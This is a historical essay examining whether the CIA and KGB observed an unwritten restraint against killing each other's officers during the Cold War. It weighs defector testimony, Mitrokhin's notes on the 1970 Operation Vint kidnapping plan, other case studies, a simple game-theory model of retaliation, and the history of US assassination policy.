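Kalugin was speaking about the attack on Skripal, so the "etiquette" he denied concerned, at least in part, how a service treats its own traitors. Intel Today omits the question he was answering and some words between his denial and his remark about winning. If he meant that no etiquette protected traitors, the record supports him, and Haviland Smith could agree without contradicting his own account. The remark about winning sounds broader, but it is a slogan, and a service that wants to win may still rule out some methods.

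Answers about the rule can depend on whom the question counts as a spy. When Intel Today asked former spies whether the old rules still held, Richard Fuisz replied that its poll was unanswerable because it did not separate people with diplomatic passports from those who had no protection if exposed. Someone asking Kalugin about "spies" could have meant CIA officers, their Soviet agents or KGB defectors, and the honest answer might have been different for each.

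The killings Kalugin has described in most detail did not involve serving CIA officers. He told RFE/RL that his department had a special unit for Soviet emigrants and their press and radio stations. He wrote about Markov's murder and about Sean Bourke, an Irishman who had helped the Soviet spy George Blake escape from a British prison. According to a review of Kalugin's memoir in The Spectator (1994), the KGB gave Bourke a brain-damaging drug so that British intelligence could not question him.

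Kalugin also found the attack on Skripal puzzling. He saw no reason to kill Skripal, who he said was "not the kind of figure" the service would deal with in that way. So even Kalugin thought the Russian services would normally leave some people alone. But he based this on whether they had a reason to kill the man, which is how the sceptics say the KGB decided.

Even if he did mean serving CIA officers, a rule could have existed without his knowledge if it was known only to the KGB's leaders. Semichastny approved the 1962 plan himself, and by Kalugin's account Andropov approved the help for Bulgaria. A chairman who had decided to spare CIA officers, or had privately promised the Americans to do so, could have refused permission without telling his subordinates why.

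Such a secret promise would be an explicit agreement between a few people, whereas Smith described an understanding that officers in the field knew about. It is hard to see how the KGB shared that understanding if the man in charge of its work against the CIA did not. By 1978 Kalugin was senior enough to attend the discussion of Markov, so if the KGB had treated the American warning in Vienna roughly two years earlier as a reminder of a common rule, he would probably have heard about it.

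John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, told Intel Today that a gentlemen's agreement against violence had "always been" in place "despite protestations to the contrary". His statement is evidence of what some Americans believed, but it cannot substitute for Soviet testimony. The sceptics can cite a named general on the Soviet side, and the defenders have no equally senior KGB officer who says he knew of the rule and followed it.

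Kalugin is not a perfect witness either. He settled in the United States and became a critic of the KGB, so he had some reason to make his old service look ruthless. The accounts of Andropov's remark about defectors and of what happened to Bourke also come from him. But he said he was present for the Markov discussion, which hurt him, since he was later questioned about the murder. His denial is good evidence that there was no rule known throughout the KGB, but much weaker evidence that there was no private promise between its chairman and the CIA.

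### What the archives might show

Documents could settle much of this disagreement. People who believe in the understanding would expect an instruction not to attack CIA officers, or Soviet notes of the Vienna meetings in which someone acknowledged a common limit. Sceptics would expect files in which officers proposed killings one by one and their superiors weighed the gain against the scandal. A rejected proposal to kill a CIA officer would be especially useful if it showed whether it was rejected for fear of retaliation or because of a common limit.

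Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, secretly copied thousands of documents and brought his notes to the West in 1992. The notes mention planned assassinations that the KGB never carried out, in many cases because the risk was too high, according to The Insider. That fits the sceptics' view of how the KGB made decisions. It is weaker evidence about the supposed limit on killing CIA officers, because the KGB could also have found a plan against a defector too risky.

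Most of the original Soviet files on such operations are still closed. President Boris Yeltsin ordered the opening of KGB archives on human rights abuses in 1992, but the Russian authorities never published meaningful material on political assassinations. Researchers have used other sources. The 1979 wanted list that Riehle used came from the archives of Ukraine's security service, and the journalist Richard Kerbaj used Lithuanian archives for his book on Lyalin. Hristo Hristov's book on Markov's murder draws on more than 90 volumes of previously undisclosed files, according to CPJ's *Beyond the Bulgarian umbrella*. These sources cover exiles and defectors better than they cover the KGB's policy towards CIA officers.

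Even a full search that found no instruction would not refute the understanding, because its defenders say that nobody wrote it down. A serious KGB plan to kill or kidnap a CIA officer would count against it if the plan reached the leadership and nobody objected that such acts were off-limits. A single plan might be a breach of a rule that the KGB usually kept, but if the leaders discussed it only in terms of risk and gain, they were probably not following a rule.

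## Plots, kidnappings and deaths that test the claim

Mitrokhin's notes describe Operation Vint (Russian for "screw"), a 1970 KGB plan to kidnap a senior CIA officer in Beirut. The KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, put the plan to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who approved it. The order provided for killing the captive if he refused to talk.

### Operation Vint

The KGB turned to Wadi Haddad to seize the American. Haddad, a Palestinian doctor, ran foreign operations for the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), a Marxist group known for hijacking airliners. He was a KGB agent code-named "Nationalist", and he tried to hide the connection even from George Habash, the group's leader. The fullest account of what the KGB wanted from him is Ynetnews' *The KGB's Middle East Files*, which draws on Mitrokhin's papers.

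Andropov told Brezhnev that the abduction would produce reliable information about American intelligence operations in the Middle East. He also promised that nobody would suspect the KGB. Palestinian groups had recently stepped up their attacks on Americans, so the Lebanese and American governments would blame those groups.

According to the KGB's file, the target was born in Denver in 1918 and had a "pathological hostility" to the Soviet Union. Watchers recorded his address, his light blue Mercury and its diplomatic number plate, and noted that he walked his black poodle alone.

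The kidnappers were to knock him out for three to five minutes with a chemical-soaked rag over his face, then inject a sedative that would leave him awake but unable to resist. They would take him to the Baalbek area and smuggle him over the border to a KGB facility near Zabadani in Syria. Interrogators there would force secrets out of him, then persuade him that he could never go home and should ask a socialist country for asylum. If he stayed silent, "he must be killed".

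The abduction never happened. Ynetnews suggests that the target, whom it calls the CIA's station chief, noticed that he was being followed and became more careful. The second volume of *The Mitrokhin Archive* (2005), by the historian Christopher Andrew and Mitrokhin, calls him the deputy head of the station and says the plan failed because he kept varying his daily routine. The book adds that Haddad's men later tried and failed to kill him.

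He would have been a serving CIA officer whether he was the chief or the deputy. If Haddad's men tried to kill him on KGB instructions, the KGB did try to murder a CIA officer, and the restraint held only because they bungled the attempt. But the book's brief mention does not settle whether the KGB ordered the attempt, knew about it beforehand or heard of it later, and Haddad had his own reasons for wanting an American intelligence officer dead.

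The kidnapping plan is a problem for anyone who believes in the understanding. In the published extracts, Andropov discusses what the KGB would gain and who would get the blame, but he does not mention a limit that both services kept. A defender could rightly point out that people who break a rule naturally do it in secret. But Andropov went ahead thinking the KGB could escape blame, and a bargain with the CIA should have given it some reason to leave the man alone even then.

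Vint also fits what Petr Deryabin had told the CIA years earlier, that Moscow was unlikely to kidnap American officials unless they were particularly knowledgeable. A senior officer of the Beirut station was about as knowledgeable a target as the KGB could find in the region. Rem Krasilnikov and his wife came to dinner with Haviland Smith in the same city, but friendly relations between individual officers evidently did not stop their superiors from planning a kidnapping.

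### How good the evidence is

Mitrokhin copied extracts from KGB files between 1972 and his retirement in 1984, and later typed up his handwritten notes. Churchill College, Cambridge, opened the typed versions to researchers in July 2014. The original files are still closed, so every account of Vint relies on his notes, and the book and the press series are not independent of each other.

West (2005) had no doubt that Mitrokhin's notes were authentic. In his review of the second volume, *The KGB's hidden hand in terrorism*, he pointed to two men who went to prison for spying after Mitrokhin's disclosures. He was more critical of the book, complaining that a reader cannot tell Mitrokhin's facts from Andrew's suppositions without constantly checking the endnotes.

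The dates in the Ynetnews account conflict. It places the decision to kidnap the officer soon after Israeli agents fired two rockets into Haddad's Beirut apartment in July 1970, but says Brezhnev approved the operation on 5 May. It also says a shipload of Soviet weapons reached Haddad in March 1970, but that Brezhnev agreed to arm him in early July. The May date is plausible for Vint, since West mentions a message from that month in which Andropov told Brezhnev that the KGB had some control over the PFLP's foreign operations. If that date is right, the Israeli attack did not lead to the plan.

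Some evidence about Haddad is independent of Mitrokhin. In 1992 the former dissident Vladimir Bukovsky secretly copied documents from the archive of the Communist Party's Central Committee. In one of them, an April 1974 memorandum in the Bukovsky Archive's *Haddad (PFLP) contacts*, Andropov told Brezhnev that the KGB had been in secret contact with Haddad since 1968. In another, published by the Bukovsky Archive (2016), Andropov called Haddad a "trusted KGB intelligence agent".

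These copies of complete documents firmly establish the relationship on which Vint depended, but they do not confirm Vint itself. The Bukovsky Archive's *January to December 1970* lists papers from that year and has no entry for the operation or for Haddad. Bukovsky could copy only a fraction of what the party kept, so the gap is not evidence against the plan. The plan was very probably real, because Mitrokhin had no obvious reason to invent it and his notes on Haddad have proved accurate where others could check them. The date, the target's rank and above all the later attempt on his life are less certain.

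### Korda and Derounian

Haddad's group captured two other Americans in 1970 because it or the KGB suspected both of working for the CIA.

According to Ynetnews, Haddad and the KGB abducted an academic named Hani Korda in August. The kidnappers took him from Lebanon to a PFLP base in Jordan and tortured him, but he would not admit to helping American intelligence and they eventually let him go. The second volume of *The Mitrokhin Archive* reports instead that Korda killed himself. West searched but found no public record of the case or any trace of an American academic who matched the description, although a university or family would probably have noticed his disappearance.

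The man's name may be misspelled. Andrew and Mitrokhin admitted in an endnote that they could not confirm its English spelling. Aniarc.am's *Armenians in Mitrokhin's KGB notes*, which draws on the typed notes, reports that Mitrokhin sometimes confused letters that look alike in Russian handwriting, such as *n* and *k*. A misspelling could explain why West found nobody by that name, but it would not explain why the two accounts disagree about whether the man survived.

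The other victim, Avedis Derounian, was certainly a real person, an Armenian-born writer who published as John Roy Carlson. According to Mitrokhin's note, which aniarc.am translates with its file reference, the Palestinians seized him in October 1970 on suspicion of links with the CIA and held him for several days in a refugee camp in Tripoli, in northern Lebanon. The American embassy asked the Lebanese president for help. Derounian escaped and took refuge in the embassy. His captors had taken his letters, photographs, addresses and two passports, which all went to the KGB for use against the "Main Adversary", its term for the United States. The note shows that the KGB benefited from the kidnapping, but not that the KGB ordered it.

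No evidence has emerged that either man worked for the CIA, but the kidnappers' beliefs matter more for testing the restraint than whether they were right. West writes that the KGB believed Korda was a CIA agent under deep cover. If it thought he was a salaried officer and still had him tortured, it was willing to seriously harm a CIA officer. But "agent" could also mean a professor who occasionally passed reports to the CIA, and the restraint did not cover such agents.

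### Haddad's plans and the murder of Richard Welch

The KGB kept working with Haddad after Vint failed. In April 1974 he described his future plans to the KGB's station chief in Lebanon, and Andropov passed them to Brezhnev in the memorandum that Bukovsky copied. The plans included operations against American and Israeli personnel in third countries to obtain information about both governments' intentions, which sounds much like the purpose of Vint. Haddad was also preparing actions against American and Israeli "representatives" in Iran, Greece, Ethiopia and Kenya.

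Andropov wrote that Haddad knew the KGB opposed terrorism "in principle". He then recommended a generally favourable answer to Haddad's request for equipment, with a separate decision on each delivery. Brezhnev had the paper circulated to five senior colleagues, including the prime minister, the defence minister and the foreign minister. All five signed, and the KGB learned of their consent three days after Andropov wrote.

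That September, Haddad secretly visited Moscow with the Central Committee's permission. He asked for disguised, foreign-made weapons, as Andropov reported in a letter reproduced in the Bukovsky Archive's *Disguised weaponry for Haddad* (2017). In May 1975 the KGB gave him 53 submachine guns, 50 handguns (ten with silencers) and 34,000 rounds of ammunition, all made abroad.

Seven months later, on 23 December 1975, gunmen shot and killed Welch outside his house in Athens as he came home from a Christmas party. An American magazine critical of the CIA had already identified him as a CIA officer, and the *Athens News* had printed his name and address. The killers belonged to the group 17 November, and no known evidence connects them with Haddad or the KGB.

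Haddad's plans nevertheless change how we should read the Vienna meeting where William Colby's officers asked the KGB whether it had been involved. The KGB could truthfully say no, but its chairman had known for more than a year and a half that Haddad, whom he was arming, intended to act against Americans in Greece. Colby's suspicion was more reasonable than he could have known. The KGB officer's anger at the meeting is poor evidence that his service thought such killings were off-limits, since he may never have heard of Haddad.

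Writers can also read too much into the KGB's connection with Haddad. In 1976 Abu Ahmed Yunis, another PFLP man on the KGB's payroll, commanded the operation that killed Francis Meloy, the American ambassador in Beirut. Ynetnews says that the KGB must have known about the operation and might even have ordered it, but concedes that Mitrokhin's papers do not mention the killing. Yunis could have acted without orders from the KGB, even though it paid him. In any case, Meloy was an ambassador, not an intelligence officer.

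### Beirut in the 1980s

William Buckley was the other CIA station chief murdered abroad during the Cold War, if a death under torture counts as murder. Militants of Hezbollah, the Shia movement then forming with Iranian help, kidnapped him on 16 March 1984, tortured him, and held him until he died in June 1985. The KGB had no known part in his kidnapping or death.

In September 1985 gunmen in Beirut seized four members of the Soviet embassy staff and killed one of them, Arkady Katkov. The other three soon came home. According to a popular story, the KGB secured their release by kidnapping and mutilating a relative of one of the militants. Young (2024), in *Alpha Males in Beirut*, treats the story as a myth from which we can learn more about the people who repeat it than about the events. Young describes them as usually Americans or other Westerners admiring "the right way to deal with terrorism".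 The story is not reliable evidence of how the KGB responded to attacks on its people.

In 1969, Lebanese soldiers shot Vladimir Vasilyev, a GRU officer who was trying to buy a French-built Mirage fighter from a Lebanese pilot named Mattar. According to The Daily Beast's *The KGB Playbook for Infiltrating the Middle East*, a go-between had promised Mattar $3 million, the Russian offered $1 million, and they settled on $2 million. The soldiers then burst in to arrest the buyers, wounding Vasilyev and another Soviet. The CIA and the Soviet services could thus both lose people in Beirut without attacking each other, and anyone who counted casualties without checking who caused them would badly misjudge how the two sides treated each other.

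### A shooting in East Germany

On 24 March 1985 a Soviet sentry shot Major Arthur Nicholson, a US Army intelligence officer, near a tank shed at Ludwigslust. Soviet soldiers kept Nicholson's driver from giving him first aid, and he bled to death. Nicholson was unarmed and in uniform, and he belonged to a liaison mission that a 1947 agreement allowed to travel in East Germany. The Soviet army had a similar mission in West Germany. In practice both missions spied on the other side's forces, and both sides knew it.

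No one has shown that the KGB, the GRU or a senior commander ordered Nicholson's shooting. The Soviets said he had entered a restricted area and ignored a warning, which the Americans denied. Soviet forces certainly killed an American intelligence officer, so the case contradicts any rule that they would never do so. It does not contradict a narrower limit between the CIA and the KGB, since neither service was involved.

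The American and Soviet commanders in Germany met in April after the shooting, and Washington then announced that the Soviets had agreed not to use force or weapons against members of the mission. Moscow disputed that account within days and did not apologise for Nicholson's death until 1988. Even though the two generals had discussed the safety of intelligence officers face to face, after a death and under a written agreement, their governments could not agree on what they had promised. It would have been even easier for two spy chiefs to remember an unwritten promise differently.

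### The early years in Austria

Capt. Eugene Karpe had just finished a posting as the American naval attaché in Bucharest when he boarded the Arlberg-Orient Express in Vienna in February 1950. His body turned up in a railway tunnel south of Salzburg. Karpe was a friend of Robert Vogeler, an American businessman whom a Hungarian court had convicted of spying that week. Many people suspected that communist agents had pushed Karpe from the train, but nobody has proved it, and he could have fallen.

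Attachés collect military information more or less openly, so Karpe was an intelligence officer in a loose sense, though he did not work for the CIA. Haviland Smith said that "something had happened early on in Vienna" before the two sides gave up violence against each other. Karpe's death roughly fits that time and place, but no evidence links it to Smith's remark.

Kidnapping was common in occupied Austria and Berlin, but the best-documented victims were Germans, Austrians and exiles from Eastern Europe. In 1953 Czech intelligence abducted Bohumil Lausman, an exiled politician, from Austria with Moscow's approval. According to the CIA study of 1964, the Soviet state security station in Vienna had orders to supply a car for the journey to Prague and arrange free passage through the Soviet zone. A service that could do this could also have taken an American officer off the street. It apparently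 did not, which is some evidence of restraint as early as the 1950s, but holding an American would have been far riskier than holding a Czech exile whom few governments would fight for.

### Fighting through others

Thomas Powers began an essay in The New York Review of Books with a clash between two fast boats on Lake Tanganyika, on the eastern edge of the Congo. The boats met in the mist, and their crews opened fire before both turned away. Both crews shouted in Cuban Spanish. One crew had come to make a revolution with Che Guevara at Soviet expense, and American intelligence had hired the other to stop them.

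Powers heard the story about a decade later from Sam Adams, a former CIA analyst who had read about it in the agency's cables and had never been to Africa. Powers reports no deaths. He places the clash in the early 1960s, but Guevara reached the Congo only in 1965, so the date is probably wrong. Even if the rest is right, the story concerns hired fighters who met by chance.

Afghanistan is a more serious case because so many people died there. The CIA bought weapons for the rebels fighting the Soviet army, including Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from 1986. Powers cites a report that Moscow's plan for winning the war relied on much greater use of the KGB. CIA-funded weapons very probably killed some KGB officers. If the understanding covered such deaths, the CIA broke it for years as a matter of policy. Hardly anyone who describes a gentlemen's agreement seems to have meant to include such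 deaths, so it must have had an unstated exception for wars, including proxy wars.

The exception is hard to apply to Haddad. The KGB armed him and the CIA armed the Afghans, and each could say that it did not choose every victim. In Vint, however, the KGB picked one CIA officer by name, had him followed and ordered his seizure, which is much closer to assassination than shipping missiles.

### Harm short of killing

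If Haviland Smith meant that the ban on rough stuff applied everywhere, the record contradicts him.

In September 1964, somebody sprayed mustard gas on Horst Schwirkmann at a monastery outside Moscow. Schwirkmann, a West German technician who had come to clear his country's embassy of hidden microphones, survived with severe burns. In January 1981, according to American officials, the KGB drugged Major James Holbrook, an assistant army attaché, during a trip to Rovno in Ukraine and tried to compromise him. Neither man worked for the CIA, but both were attacked despite having diplomatic protection.

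The CIA's worst known treatment of a KGB man was its imprisonment of Yuri Nosenko, who defected in 1964. Some of the agency's counterintelligence officers decided that the KGB had sent him to deceive them. They held him in isolation without trial for more than three years, much of that time in a specially built cell. Tennent Bagley, an officer on the case, included "liquidate the man" in a private list of ways to end the affair. He later said he had not meant it seriously. The CIA eventually freed Nosenko and paid him compensation.

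Nosenko had defected, but his jailers believed he was still a loyal KGB officer on a mission. They were therefore willing to do to a supposed KGB officer much of what the Soviets complained about, though they did not kill him.

The KGB also used chemicals for routine surveillance. In August 1985 the State Department announced that the KGB had been putting a nearly invisible powder, which the press called "spy dust", on things that American embassy staff in Moscow touched. The powder rubbed off on people they met, which helped the KGB trace their contacts. Embassy staff feared it might cause cancer, but American scientists concluded a few months later that it posed no health hazard at the levels they had found. The KGB wanted to follow the Americans, not hurt them, but it seems not to have cared much about the risk.

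The same is probably true of the microwaves. From 1953 the Soviets aimed a beam at the upper floors of the American embassy in Moscow from a nearby apartment building, at times for up to 14 hours a day. Its purpose is still uncertain, but Michel (2023), in *The Time Russians Really Did Target Americans With Microwaves*, finds some support for the theory that it was meant to activate hidden listening devices. In 1952 the Americans had discovered a bug in a carved wooden seal at the ambassador's residence, and it worked only when someone directed radio waves at it from outside.

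The US government knew about the microwave beam for years before it told the staff in 1976. One study found that as many as a third of the employees had raised white blood cell counts, which returned to normal within weeks after they left Moscow. Two former ambassadors died of cancer. None of this proves that the microwaves made anyone ill, and the question came up again decades later in the dispute over Havana Syndrome.

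The American protests are worth comparing with the secret complaints between the services. Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised the beam with the Soviet foreign minister in 1967, and Presidents Ford and Carter both took it up with Moscow. They objected to exposing people to radiation. As far as Michel reports, they did not appeal to any code about how to treat intelligence officers, which would have been an odd argument to make for a whole embassy. Brezhnev called the complaint "stupidity" in 1977. The beam grew weaker but continued on and off until the late 1980s.

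### Which cases count

How serious a breach was depends partly on whether the rival service meant to kill and on who approved the attack.

| Case | Serving intelligence officer? | Did the rival service order it? | Was death intended? | Who approved it? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene Karpe, 1950 | Naval attaché | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Died on a railway line |
| Yuri Nosenko, 1964–67 | Defector; his captors thought he still served the KGB | Yes, the CIA | No | Senior CIA officials | Held in isolation, later freed |
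| Lake Tanganyika, 1960s | No, hired Cubans | No, a chance meeting | In the exchange of fire | Nobody, as far as is known | Both boats withdrew |
| Operation Vint, 1970 | Yes, CIA | Yes, the KGB | If he stayed silent | Andropov and Brezhnev | Abduction never took place |
| Later attempt on the same man | Yes, CIA | Unclear | Yes | Unknown | Failed |
| Hani Korda, 1970 | Unproven | Yes, according to the press account | Unclear | Unknown | Freed, or killed himself |
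| Avedis Derounian, 1970 | No evidence of it | Not shown | No sign of it | Unknown | Escaped |
| Richard Welch, 1975 | Yes, CIA | No | Yes | 17 November | Shot dead |
| William Buckley, 1984–85 | Yes, CIA | No | Unclear | Hezbollah | Died in captivity |
| Arthur Nicholson, 1985 | Yes, US Army | No order known | Disputed | Nobody, as far as is known | Shot dead |

Only the Vint case clearly breaks a rule against violence between the CIA and the KGB, if there was one. The later attempt on the officer's life would be a worse breach, but only if the KGB was behind it. Welch and Buckley fall outside the rule because other groups killed them, Nicholson because a Soviet army sentry shot him, and the Cubans on Lake Tanganyika because they were not officers. Derounian also falls outside it, unless someone finds that the KGB ordered his kidnapping and believed he was a CIA officer. Nosenko's imprisonment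 would have broken a general promise of decent treatment, but not a ban on killing. Karpe, Korda and the Soviet officer who died in Peru cannot be classified until someone establishes what happened to them.

None of these cases is a proven killing of a CIA officer by the KGB or of a KGB officer by the CIA, so they fit the pattern of restraint. But they cast doubt on the claim that the two sides had an understanding. In 1970 the two men whose opinion mattered most on the Soviet side were willing to have a CIA officer kidnapped and, if necessary, killed, so either they knew of no limit or they did not feel bound by it. A limit could still have developed later, perhaps after the American warning in Vienna or through the secret channel of 1983, but Devine and Smith both described one already in place by 1970.

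## Why the two services held back

Soviet leaders approved Operation Vint, so a limit that both services relied on cannot fully explain why nobody has proved that either one killed an officer of the other. Most of the other explanations are that a service weighed what it would gain from a killing against what it would lose. Several may have applied at once, but they lead to different predictions about when a service would kill, and whom.

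| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | More killing when a service can hide its part, or when the rival cannot hit back |
| Expulsion was cheaper | Little violence by host governments; more in third countries, and against exiles and defectors, whom Moscow could not expel from the West |
| Killing a replaceable officer gained little | Ordinary officers are safe; any plots concern the few who are hard to replace |
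| A known officer was worth more alive | Surveillance, entrapment and offers of recruitment; kidnapping for information rather than murder |
| Fear of a wider war | More restraint as nuclear arsenals grow; secrecy about any violence that does occur |
| Control by political leaders | Plots that start and stop with decisions at the top; few killings by officers acting alone |
| Professional fellow feeling | Reluctance among the officers who would have to plan or carry out a killing |

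### Retaliation as a repeated game

Martha Peterson thought the KGB had not beaten her because the FBI could have done the same to a Soviet officer. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do, can show when such a threat is strong enough to deter an attack. Two services that face each other year after year are in a "repeated game", in which each must weigh a gain today against how the other will behave later.

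Suppose that in each period either service can kill one of the other's officers. While both hold back, neither gains or loses anything. A killing gives the service responsible a one-time gain, g. With probability q, the victim's service works out who did it, and from the next period on the two services kill each other's officers indefinitely. Each then has a net loss of L per period, counting what it gains from its own killings. If the victim's service never finds out, nothing changes.

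A distant loss matters less than an immediate one. Each service gives the next period's loss a weight of d, a number between 0 and 1, the loss after that a weight of d², and so on. The whole future loss is dL + d²L + d³L + …, which adds up to dL/(1 − d). The killer suffers it only if the rival attributes the death, so restraint pays when

g < q × dL/(1 − d)

If g = 10, L = 4 and d = 0.9, the future loss is 0.9 × 4 ÷ 0.1 = 36, and restraint is the better choice only if q is above 10/36, or about 0.28. If the service hires a proxy and q falls to 0.1, the expected loss falls to 3.6, and the killing leaves the service 6.4 better off. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how much the KGB valued killing a CIA officer. The example is useful for seeing which changes make restraint easier or harder.

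With these numbers, a service with a good proxy should kill repeatedly, because after each undetected killing it would face the same choice in the next period and decide the same way. If each killing carried a 10 percent risk of exposure, the chance of twenty all staying hidden would be only about 12 percent. The Cold War lasted more than forty years, and nobody has firmly attributed even one such killing to the KGB. Either proxies did not hide a state's role that well, or the gain was much smaller than 10.

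Proxies had drawbacks. The CIA study of 1964 suggests that by the time Bogdan Stashynsky committed his murders in Munich, the KGB had ruled out non-Soviet killers for security reasons. Hiring a killer may make an order harder to trace, but it also adds another person who can confess. The KGB's own men were also a security risk, as the defections of Stashynsky and Nikolai Khokhlov showed.

Poison offered another way to lower the risk. In a chapter of the book edited by Trenta and Avramov, Glenn Cross and Richard Beedham point out that poison can make a murder look like a heart attack, a stroke or an illness, and that investigators often discover it late. Late discovery alone weakens the threat of retaliation. Lev Rebet's murder stayed hidden for four years. If a period is a year and attribution comes four years late, the future loss in the example drops from 36 to about 24, and q must exceed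 roughly 0.42 for restraint to be the better choice.

A weaker threat can deter a killing when the gain is smaller. If g is 1 instead of 10, any q above about 0.03 is enough, so even the proxy with a 10 percent risk is not worth hiring. If the officer is worth more alive than dead, g is negative and the service would hold back without any threat. Petr Deryabin's opinion that killing an Allied official would be unprofitable is compatible with the retaliation argument, because a small gain would explain why a fairly weak threat could have been enough.

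The model is very simplified. It assumes that nobody blames the wrong enemy, yet William Colby suspected the KGB of a murder that Greek militants had committed. If mutual killing had followed every such suspicion, a third party could have started it. The model also assumes endless revenge, but a real service could have killed one officer in return and stopped, or its government could have expelled fifty diplomats instead. A milder response does less damage if the suspicion is wrong, but it also deters less.

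The two sides also may not have been equally exposed. If one service lost only 1 per period from mutual killing, its total future loss would be 9, so a gain of 10 would tempt it to kill even if it was certain to be caught. In *Another tool against terror* (2001), the political scientist Ward Thomas argued that the United States, as an open society, was probably more vulnerable to assassination than its enemies and less good at it. He was discussing leaders and terrorists after the attacks of September 11. If the point also holds for intelligence officers, the KGB had less to fear from mutual killing than the CIA did.

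Finally, the formula treats each service as a single decision-maker, although in both countries politicians could overrule the spies or push them further than they wanted to go.

### What American presidents allowed

On 10 August 1962 senior American officials met to discuss their campaign against Cuba, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked them to consider "the elimination or assassination of Fidel". William Harvey, who ran the CIA's Cuban operations, objected only to raising the subject in that meeting. CIA director John McCone later telephoned McNamara to warn him against mentioning assassination again, and the minutes omitted the suggestion.

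In *‘The Scarlet A’ of Assassination*, Luca Trenta, a scholar of American assassination policy, recounts the meeting as one example of officials' habit of speaking in hints, keeping presidents' wishes off paper and sometimes destroying or falsifying records. In one plot, the CIA arranged for Raúl Castro, Fidel's brother, to die in a plane accident. Headquarters cabled Havana to call it off only after the plane had left. Richard Bissell, who ran the agency's covert operations, later agreed that officials sent such cables partly to protect themselves on the record.

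The CIA plotted many times to kill Fidel Castro, sometimes by absurd means. The National Security Archive (2025) lists toxic cigars, exploding seashells, a contaminated diving suit and a partnership with the mafia. The CIA also plotted to kill Patrice Lumumba, the prime minister of the Congo. Gordon Gray, President Eisenhower's national security assistant, told a meeting that the president had "extremely strong feelings on the necessity for very straightforward action". The officials present agreed not to rule out any activity that might help to get rid of Lumumba. His Congolese enemies killed him in January 1961, before the CIA had carried out its own plot to poison him. The historian Christopher Andrew, quoted by History News Network, concluded that all the CIA's assassination plots "had either failed or been abandoned".

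These cases show that American leaders did not refuse on principle to have foreigners killed. No comparable plot against a KGB officer has come to light. Officials were careful to keep such plots off paper, so the lack of a document proves less than it otherwise would. But the Church Committee searched for assassination plots with access to at least some of the CIA's files, and the cases it reported concerned political leaders and a Chilean general.

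In her chapter for Trenta and Avramov, Melinda Haas examines what led Washington to escalate to assassination in the early Cold War. She considers the danger that communism would spread to neighbouring countries, whether a friendly successor was available, whether the CIA had people in place, and how strong the local opposition was. Most of these factors do not apply to a KGB officer, whom Moscow would have replaced with another. Cuba and the Congo were also far less able than the Soviet Union to retaliate against CIA staff around the world. The choice of targets in the American plots therefore supports the view that the services held back because killing a rival officer would gain little and they feared retaliation.

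The assassination plots became public partly through President Gerald Ford. In January 1975 he told editors of The New York Times that the intelligence files contained things that would blacken the reputation of every president since Truman. "Like what?" one of them asked. "Like assassinations!" Ford said, and quickly added that this was off the record, according to History News Network. The Church Committee published its report on the plots that November, over Ford's objections and only after Senator Frank Church had threatened to resign.

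The committee wanted a law that would make it a crime to assassinate a foreign official or conspire to do so, except in war. Ford's attorney general, Edward Levi, supported legislation, but Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told the National Security Council that a law stopping the president from ordering assassination would be "an act of insanity and national humiliation". Kissinger's view prevailed, and in February 1976 Ford issued Executive Order 11905, which forbade government employees to take part in "political assassination" but did not define the term. Trenta (2018), in *‘An act of insanity and national humiliation’*, argues from White House papers that Ford issued the order to head off a law, and that its vagueness was deliberate. A draft of Ford's announcement warned against binding the president's hands so tightly that the country became "a helpless giant".

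Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the ban protected a KGB officer. The committee's proposed law would probably have protected one, since it covered foreign officials killed for their political views, actions or statements. Jimmy Carter's version of the order dropped the word "political" and extended the ban to people acting on the government's behalf, and Ronald Reagan kept that wording in Executive Order 12333 in 1981. Neither order defined assassination. In the Reagan years Stanley Sporkin, the CIA's chief lawyer, advised that the ban applied only to heads of state, which would have excluded every KGB officer. W. Hays Parks, an Army lawyer, took a broader view in a government legal memorandum of 1989. Usher (2026) summarises it in *Killing Khamenei* as holding that an intelligence agency committed an assassination if it killed a foreign official in peacetime.

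For part of the 1980s, the CIA had a legal opinion under which the assassination ban did not stop it from killing a KGB officer. Other laws and ordinary caution still applied, and nobody has shown that the CIA killed one. The ban dates from 1976, nearly three decades after the CIA was founded, so it cannot explain earlier American restraint. It probably helped after that, because it gave any official who disliked a proposal an easy reason to refuse.

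Executive Order 12333 remains in force, and it also forbids intelligence agencies to take part indirectly in prohibited activities or to ask others to carry them out. But presidents and their lawyers decide what the order means, and since the 1986 bombing of Muammar Gaddafi's compound in Libya they have found exceptions for self-defence and for strikes on command centres where a leader might be present. On 28 February 2026 Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, using American intelligence about his location. Usher, a former CIA officer, writes that the American doctrine on killing foreign leaders "did not survive the day". Just Security's *Khamenei’s Killing and the Perilous Death of the Assassination Ban* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, though it acknowledges that the lawyers Marko Milanovic and Michael Schmitt consider Khamenei a lawful target.

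### What Soviet leaders allowed

The KGB's chairmen also decided on killings themselves or referred the decision to the party leadership, as Andropov did in the Vint case. In Masters and Devine, Jack Devine bases his remark about the plans the Politburo scrapped on Mitrokhin's notes and the accounts of defectors such as Oleg Kalugin. Such control would explain why so few KGB officers seem to have killed on their own initiative. It does not explain why the leaders refused to approve killings, and they did approve one in the Vint case.

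Oleg Lyalin's defection gave the two services a strong reason for caution. Lyalin began training in sabotage and assassination in March 1967, according to *The Defector* (Miller, 2026). The following year the KGB prepared to send him into Czechoslovakia as an American tourist of German origin, but dropped the mission once Moscow had the unrest there under control. He arrived in London in April 1969, posing as a trade official. The journalist Richard Kerbaj said in RNZ's *The womanising Soviet spy who helped rescue MI5* that Lyalin was there to draw up contingency plans to assassinate politicians and attack Britain's emergency food supplies. Such plans were not orders to kill anyone, but preparing for violence was Lyalin's job in Department V, the successor to the Thirteenth Department.

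Lyalin defected on 3 September 1971, and within weeks Britain had expelled or barred 105 Soviet officials. MuckRock's *A counterintelligence success years in the making* cites a description of this as the biggest single action any Western government had taken against Moscow. Britain had learned that a Soviet officer was planning murder on its territory. The expulsions removed much of the Soviet intelligence presence in London at once, without killing anyone.

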